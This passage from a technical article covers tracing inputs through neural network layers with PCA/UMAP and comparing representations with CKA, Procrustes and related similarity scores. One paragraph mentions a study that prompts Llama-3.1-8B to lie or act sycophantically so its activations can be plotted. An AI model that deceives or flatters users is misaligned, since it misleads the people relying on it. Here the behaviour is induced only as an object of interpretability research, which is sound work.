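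The separation appeared in both models, in PCA and in every UMAP run, including runs with extreme outliers. It remained in PCA after the researchers scaled all vectors to the same length. To their knowledge, nobody had documented it before. Its cause is still unclear. Each part might add a nearly constant vector whatever the text, and that alone could produce two regions, especially in PCA plots without centring. Subtracting each part's average output before plotting would show whether the two parts also differ in how they respond to particular words.

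The paper is also unclear about which GPT-2 it used. It names GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11. That numbering matches the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks.

Ning and colleagues' other main finding is that nearly every token in LLaMa's vocabulary produced a very long vector when it came first in a text, so the special start marker is not the only cause. The vector grows after the first few blocks, stays long through the middle ones and shrinks near the end. The first token's trail would therefore move far from the others and then return, which a viewer might mistake for a change in how the model represents the word. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, which may be how LLaMa detects the position, but the researchers did not establish the mechanism.

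Position affects other tokens too. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and these vectors form a kind of helix that remains visible in the middle blocks. If one group of prompts is longer than another, their last tokens have different positions, and this alone can make the groups follow different paths.

Ning and colleagues also give a clear example of false neighbours. In one UMAP plot of LLaMa's activations, a full stop at the end of a recipe title landed almost exactly on top of a group of table symbols from another book. The full stop's vector was nearly perpendicular to that of one of the symbols, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, while the symbols had a similarity of about 0.9 to each other. The full stop and the symbols had little in common except that UMAP had placed both far from everything else.

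### Trails in newer language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to newer models. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses trails for five families of prompts in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model has a single PCA plot of selected layers, with a line joining each prompt's positions across those layers. The paper reports that prompts with related meanings form tight clusters in the late layers of all three models.

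Because three models agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the late layers of a language model prepare the next token, so prompts with similar likely continuations may move close together regardless of their meaning. Prompts on the same subject with different likely continuations would test this.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) covers a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It includes a PCA plot of the residual stream at each of the 32 layers for tasks that involve lying, sycophancy and spatial reasoning, and for a control task on hallucination. The plots are only illustrations. The researchers calculated similarities and the amount of rotation between layers from the full activations. This was sensible, especially since Procrustes alignment would have hidden the rotation. However, each task has its own system prompt. The lying prompt, for example, tells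 the model to oppose the truth. A difference between two tasks' plots could therefore come from the wording of the instructions as well as from the behaviour.

Trails can also follow an example through a looped language model, which runs its activations through the same set of layers several times before answering. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots these paths for four such models on school mathematics problems. Its extra plots use randomly selected problems and tokens near the beginning, middle and end. Random selection is good practice for any paper with trails, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a striking path is typical.

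### From an observation to a claim

In the SVHN study, a pattern in a plot led to a prediction and then to an experiment. The same approach would work for the fish in GoogLeNet.

The first step is to define the group without using the plot. The group could be all validation photographs of fish in which a person's hands or face are visible. Having someone who hasn't seen the plot label the photographs keeps the test independent of it. The test also requires two comparison groups, one of fish without people and one of people without fish.

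**2. Measure the movement in the full activations.** Let m_P be the average activation vector for people without fish, and m_F the average for fish without people. For a photograph with activations x, calculate

t = (x − m_P) · (m_F − m_P) / ‖m_F − m_P‖²

The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The value of t is 0 for a photograph at the average for people and 1 for one at the average for fish. For example, with m_P at (0, 0), m_F at (4, 0) and a photograph at (1, 3), t is 4/16, or 0.25. If m_P stays at (0, 0) in a later layer while m_F moves to (10, 0) and the photograph moves to (7, 2), t rises to 0.7. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging a layer's activations doesn't change t, so the researcher can compare layers without aligning them.

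Plotting the group's average t at every layer would show whether the fish move suddenly at the end or approach gradually while still appearing separate in UMAP. The same calculation for dogs with people would show whether they really move earlier. Because t describes only one direction, it would also help to count nearest neighbours, excluding members of the group so that they can't fill each other's lists.

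**3. Rule out other explanations.** The researcher lists what else the photographs share and finds examples that have some of these features but not others. Photographs of fish lying on the deck of a boat have the setting but no person, and photographs of fish held up indoors have a person but no water. If the fish on deck follow the same path as the held fish, people are probably not the reason. In language models, common alternative explanations are the length of the text, the recorded token, its position and repeated phrases.

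**4. Intervention.** Changing the input tests what the group responds to. The researcher can cover the person in each photograph and record the activations again. Covering any part of a photograph might move its point, so the researcher should also cover an equally large piece of background as a control. If covering the person raises t at 12-Inception much more than covering the background does, the person was lowering t at that layer.

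Changing the activations tests whether later layers use the difference. At 12-Inception, the researcher adds a multiple of m_F − m_P to the activations of a held fish, enough to bring t to 1, and runs the remaining layers. This requires averages of the unpooled activations, because the next layer receives those. The researcher then repeats the run with a random change of the same length. If the score for the correct fish rises only with the m_F − m_P change, later layers use that direction to recognise the fish. If both changes have the same effect, the fish's position in the plot may not matter to the network's answer.

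## Comparing two networks, and what a similarity score leaves out

Following inputs from one network to another works much like following them from layer to layer, but with many more possible comparisons. A network with 20 recorded layers and one with 18 form 360 pairs of layers, so researchers usually score every pair for similarity first and plot only a few.

1. Run the same probe set through both networks, showing both the same part of each photograph even if they expect different image sizes.
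2. Pool the activations by the same rule in both networks, and fit one embedding per layer.
3. Calculate a similarity score for every pair of layers and draw the scores as a heatmap, with a row for each layer of one network and a column for each layer of the other.
4. Choose a pair, rotate one embedding onto the other, and show the two views side by side.
5. Select a group of inputs in one view and see where they are in the other.

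In Li and Scheidegger's interface, clicking a cell of the heatmap opens views of the two layers it compares, and dragging points in one view also rotates the other. If the networks process images in similar stages, the highest similarity scores lie roughly along the heatmap's diagonal.

### CKA and the Procrustes score

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists centred kernel alignment (CKA) among the most widely used scores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, with one row per input and each column's mean already subtracted. The linear version is

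CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

XᵀY has one entry for every pair of neurons made up of one neuron from each layer. Each entry is the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all inputs. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The same score can also be described in terms of pairs of inputs. XXᵀ is a table with one entry for each pair, and an entry is large when the layer represents the two inputs as alike. YYᵀ is the same kind of table for the other layer. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector.

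Li and Scheidegger's score comes from the Procrustes alignment:

s(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F · ‖Y‖_F)

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. This sum is the best match any rotation can achieve, as shown in the derivation of the Procrustes rotation. (Li and Scheidegger write the denominator differently, but it has the same value.) If both matrices are scaled to norm 1, the squared distance remaining after the best rotation is 2 − 2s.

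Both scores run from 0 to 1. Neither changes if someone rotates or mirrors a layer's activations, reorders its neurons or multiplies all its values by the same positive number. Both generally change if someone stretches the activations in one direction only, as in this example:

| Input | Y | X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

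XᵀY has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values add up to 8. The squared entries of X and of Y each add up to 10. The Procrustes score is therefore 8/10, or 0.80. The numerator of CKA is 4² + 4² = 32. XᵀX has 2 and 8 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 8 and 2, so each has a norm of √68. CKA is therefore 32/68, or 0.47.

In both layers the inputs form a cross with one long arm and one short one, but inputs 1 and 2 are on the long arm in Y and on the short arm in X. No rotation can correct this, because a quarter turn would put inputs 1 and 2 where 3 and 4 belong. CKA gives a lower score than Procrustes because it squares the spread along each arm. The two scores are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.47 doesn't necessarily indicate less similarity than a Procrustes score of 0.80.

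An older family of scores gives this pair a perfect 1. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of neurons in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible, so it ignores any stretching that a change of weights can undo. One argument for ignoring such stretching is that the next layer could undo it too. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives the same result for all layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With 10,000 photographs and a layer of 40,768 values, such a score would be useless for distinguishing representations.

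### Scores on UMAP embeddings

To save time, Li and Scheidegger calculate the Procrustes score on their 15-dimensional UMAP embeddings. To test whether UMAP preserves enough of each layer for this to work, they trained four convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and compared the Procrustes scores with CKA on the original activations. The correlations were 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.96, and the heatmaps had similar blocks.

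This is good evidence that the embeddings preserve the broad relations between layers. It is weaker evidence about how layers compare across architectures, because there is one correlation per network, so the comparison seems to cover only layers within each network. Neighbouring layers tend to be more alike than distant ones, so any two reasonable scores would correlate to some extent. The correlation would be higher still if the calculation included each layer's comparison with itself, where both scores equal 1.

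Li and Scheidegger also found that CKA depends on the probe set. They compared the layers of GoogLeNet using photographs from one ImageNet class at a time, and the heatmap changed from class to class. A single-class probe set leaves out the large differences between classes, so the score reflects only how each layer arranges photographs of, say, one breed of dog.

Some of the variation may come from sample size, because each class has only 50 validation photographs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of features to samples and can report spurious similarity. For two unrelated layers with p columns of random, normally distributed values each, linear CKA on n inputs is about

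p / (n + p)

With 1,000 columns, this is 0.95 for 50 inputs and 0.02 for 50,000. Real activations vary strongly in far fewer directions than they have columns, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can still be large. A researcher can estimate it by shuffling the rows of one matrix and recalculating the score. Scoring random sets of 50 photographs from mixed classes would show how much the heatmap varies just because of which photographs were chosen.

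### ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet

In their main comparison of two architectures, Li and Scheidegger compare a middle layer of GoogLeNet with one of ResNet-50. The similarity score is 0.810, and dogs, vehicles, food, and a group of insects and snakes appear in corresponding places in the aligned views. But man-made objects, including electronics, buildings and clothing, form a cluster in GoogLeNet and are more scattered in ResNet-50.

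A score of 0.810 is low enough to allow such a difference. When both embeddings are scaled to the same size, the average squared distance between a photograph's two positions is 2 − 2 × 0.810 = 0.38 times the average squared distance of a photograph from the centre. The score doesn't show whether every photograph is slightly out of place or a few groups are completely out of place.

A very high score can hide a large local difference. Suppose two embeddings of 50,000 photographs are identical, except that 500 photographs (1%) at a typical distance from the centre are on the opposite side in one of them. The Procrustes score would still be at least about 0.98.

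### Does the difference lie in the networks or in UMAP?

The scatter of objects in ResNet-50 could come from how the network represents them or from how UMAP happened to lay them out. Li and Scheidegger report only one fit per layer in their main text, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Repeating each fit with several random seeds would show whether chance explains the cluster. It would also give a baseline for the score of 0.810. If two UMAP fits of the *same* layer score only 0.85 against each other, the two networks are almost as similar as this method can detect.

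The researcher also needs to confirm the difference in the full activations, using the same kind of neighbour count as for the night-time photographs. Here ImageNet's labels for electronics, buildings and clothing can define the group. For each network, the researcher calculates the share of these photographs' 15 nearest neighbours that belong to the group, leaving out neighbours of the same class.

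If 60% of the neighbours belong to the group in GoogLeNet and 57% in ResNet-50, most of the visible difference comes from UMAP. If the shares are 60% and 30%, the networks' representations differ. Leaving out each photograph's own class matters because otherwise nearly all of its neighbours might show, for example, the same type of keyboard.

A real difference between these two layers might not hold for the architectures as a whole. ResNet-50 might form the same cluster one block later, so the researcher should repeat the count in nearby layers. Networks with the same architecture can also differ because they started training from different random weights, so attributing the cluster to GoogLeNet's design would require several trained copies of each network.

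### Do the scores track what networks do?

A similarity score is only useful if it responds to differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether CKA, the Procrustes distance and PWCCA do this, mainly on BERT language models. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

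They first checked whether random initialisation affected each measure. For five pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds, they compared every layer with every other. According to PWCCA, the two versions of layer 7 were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA placed the two versions closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of one network. With Procrustes, the two versions were closer together than two layers of one network only if those layers were four or five apart.

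They then removed information from a layer by deleting its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once its score exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random seeds. For BERT's last layer, CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. A simple classifier's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews had by then fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes detected the change with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

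CKA can miss changes in low-variance directions because squaring gives high-variance directions most of the weight. Suppose a layer has one direction with a singular value of 10 and 50 directions with a singular value of 1. Deleting the 50 small directions removes a third of the variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced layer is still 0.998, while the Procrustes score falls to 0.82. CKA barely drops even if the network uses those small directions to distinguish similar classes.

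Ding and colleagues also measured how well each score's ranking of differences between representations agreed with differences in behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Sentiment classifier's accuracy | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment classifier's accuracy | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
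| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on unusual sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes was rarely the best but never far behind, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for better measures. In the last three rows, no score tracked behaviour well, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that two networks will perform equally well on unfamiliar inputs.

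These results only partly support Li and Scheidegger's choice of formula, because Ding and colleagues calculated the Procrustes distance on the activations themselves. A score calculated on UMAP embeddings is also affected by whatever UMAP has lost or exaggerated.

### How a few points can change CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also react too strongly. They compared a representation with a copy in which they had moved some of the points. If they move a single point further and further away, linear CKA approaches

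1/(n − 1) · ‖x̂‖² / mean ‖x‖² · √D

where n is the number of inputs, x̂ is the moved point's original position, and the mean is over all inputs. D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary, which is (Σλ)² / Σλ² for the variances λ of the principal components. With 10,000 inputs, 50 effective directions and a point at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0007. The other 9,999 points haven't moved at all.

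The Procrustes score has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the moved point is 100 times as far from the centre as a typical one, and the others vary equally in 50 directions, CKA falls to about 0.14 and Procrustes to about 0.71. Checking the lengths of the rows before calculating either score would reveal the problem.

Moving a whole class has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues shifted one class away from the others in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, without crossing the boundaries that separate the classes. CKA dropped quickly towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and shifted activations with over 90% accuracy.

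They also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA heatmap they wanted while keeping its outputs nearly the same. In one case they made all the layers look similar to one another, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In others, the heatmap resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword. A PCA plot of the last hidden layer in the network with similar layers showed that the training had produced the misleading score by moving some of the images in one class far away from everything else.

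Ordinary training doesn't optimise for a particular heatmap, and Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to discredit CKA. But the problem also occurs naturally. They cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs caused the large blocks of similar layers in CKA heatmaps of very wide or deep networks. They recommend using several measures and suggest that visualisation can also help.

### Newer benchmarks

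Two representations still have no single correct similarity score, so later benchmarks specify what a score should detect. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) provides six tests for 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests compare scores with differences in the networks' accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether a score can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or altered inputs. The last test, the most relevant to following inputs through a network, checks whether similarity decreases as layers get further apart.

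*From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses this benchmark to test new measures, describes the performance of similarity measures as very task-dependent.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, asked whether similarity scores can tell families of image classifiers apart. They compared 35 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. For each score, they calculated how far the similarities within families exceeded those between families, relative to their spread. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in another, separated the families best, at 3.95. Procrustes scored 3.03, and linear regression from one network's activations to the other's scored 2.02. They didn't test CKA.

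Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes models in the same family should be more alike. If two families have learned similar representations, a score that separates them clearly may reflect unimportant details. Their ranking is useful for identifying a model's family, but less so for predicting its behaviour.

An increase in one score is also limited evidence that two networks are becoming alike in general. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that each measure preserves only some relations between inputs.

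### Finding the inputs that two networks treat differently

A score for a whole layer doesn't identify the inputs behind a low value. Comparing each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks does, without a projection or alignment. One measure is the Jaccard similarity, which *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) includes among its measures for language models. For input i,

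J_i = |A_i ∩ B_i| / |A_i ∪ B_i|

where A_i and B_i are the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. If k is 15 and the sets share 10 inputs, together they contain 20, so J_i is 0.5. The average over all inputs gives a score for the layer, while sorting the individual values puts the inputs with the least agreement at the top of a list.

This measure can differ sharply from the other scores. In the four-input example, the Procrustes score is 0.80, but no input has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. Input 1 is closest to inputs 3 and 4 in Y and to input 2 in X.

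A low overlap needs a baseline, because 50 nearly identical photographs can replace one another as neighbours without any meaningful change. One baseline is the overlap between two copies of the same architecture trained from different seeds. If an input's overlap is low there too, its neighbours are probably unstable in general. Recalculating the overlap with a larger k, such as 150, shows whether the input has moved to another region or only changed places with similar inputs nearby.

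To find groups, a researcher can compare pairs of inputs instead. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researcher would link two photographs if one is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours in GoogLeNet but ranks below 1,000th in ResNet-50. Sets of photographs with many links among them are groups that only GoogLeNet brings together. Swapping the two networks finds the groups specific to ResNet-50. The cutoffs are arbitrary, so a convincing group should still appear when both are changed. If the man-made objects formed such a group, the finding would no longer depend on UMAP.

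*Parallel Embeddings* (Arendt, Nur and colleagues, 2020) automates a similar search but still depends on a projection. The software reduces each representation to two dimensions with UMAP, divides each picture into clusters, and groups inputs that follow the same sequence of clusters across all the networks into *cohorts*. The display shows where cohorts merge or separate. In a user study, people compared models more accurately with this tool than with TensorBoard's Embedding Projector, which shows one embedding at a time. However, if UMAP splits a continuous group in one network, the software reports the split as a difference between the networks. Clustering the activations directly would avoid this.

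### Mapping whole representations as single points

Comparing networks in pairs becomes impractical with dozens of them, since 50 networks form 1,225 pairs even with one layer from each. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah suggested a map in which each point stands for a whole representation instead of a single input. Geoffrey Hinton named the t-SNE version of this map "meta-SNE".

1. For each representation, calculate the distance between every pair of inputs.
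2. Write these distances as one long vector, with the pairs always in the same order.
3. Project the vectors from all the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE or another method.

Rotating a representation or swapping two neurons leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so it doesn't move the point on the map. The example with four inputs has six distances. Inputs 1 and 2 are 4 apart in Y and 2 apart in X, inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart in Y and 4 apart in X, and the other four distances are √5 in both. The two vectors of distances are therefore √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, apart.

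Unlike CKA, this method is sensitive to overall scale. Doubling all of a network's activations doubles the distances and changes the network's position on the map. Dividing each vector by its average distance removes this effect. Each vector contains one distance per pair of inputs, which is about 500,000 distances for 1,000 inputs and 1.25 billion for 50,000, so the probe set has to be small.

Such a map is better than aligned views for questions about many networks, such as whether training runs with different settings end up with similar representations. Olah imagined a researcher watching a network move across the map during training and lowering the learning rate if the network approached a region where earlier networks' rates had been too high. The map doesn't show which inputs account for the distance between two networks, so Olah linked each point to an ordinary plot of that network's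 representation, and each point in that plot to its image.

Researchers can also build the map from similarity scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) did this for recurrent networks on three tasks, using CKA and a variant of CCA. It arranged the networks with multidimensional scaling and found that they clustered by architecture with either score.

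The choice of score affects how accurate such a map can be. Davari and colleagues note that CKA doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so networks A and B can both appear close to C but too far from each other for any map to show all three distances correctly. The Procrustes distance √(2 − 2s) does obey it. As with individual inputs, t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups of networks, so the original scores are better evidence of how different two groups are.
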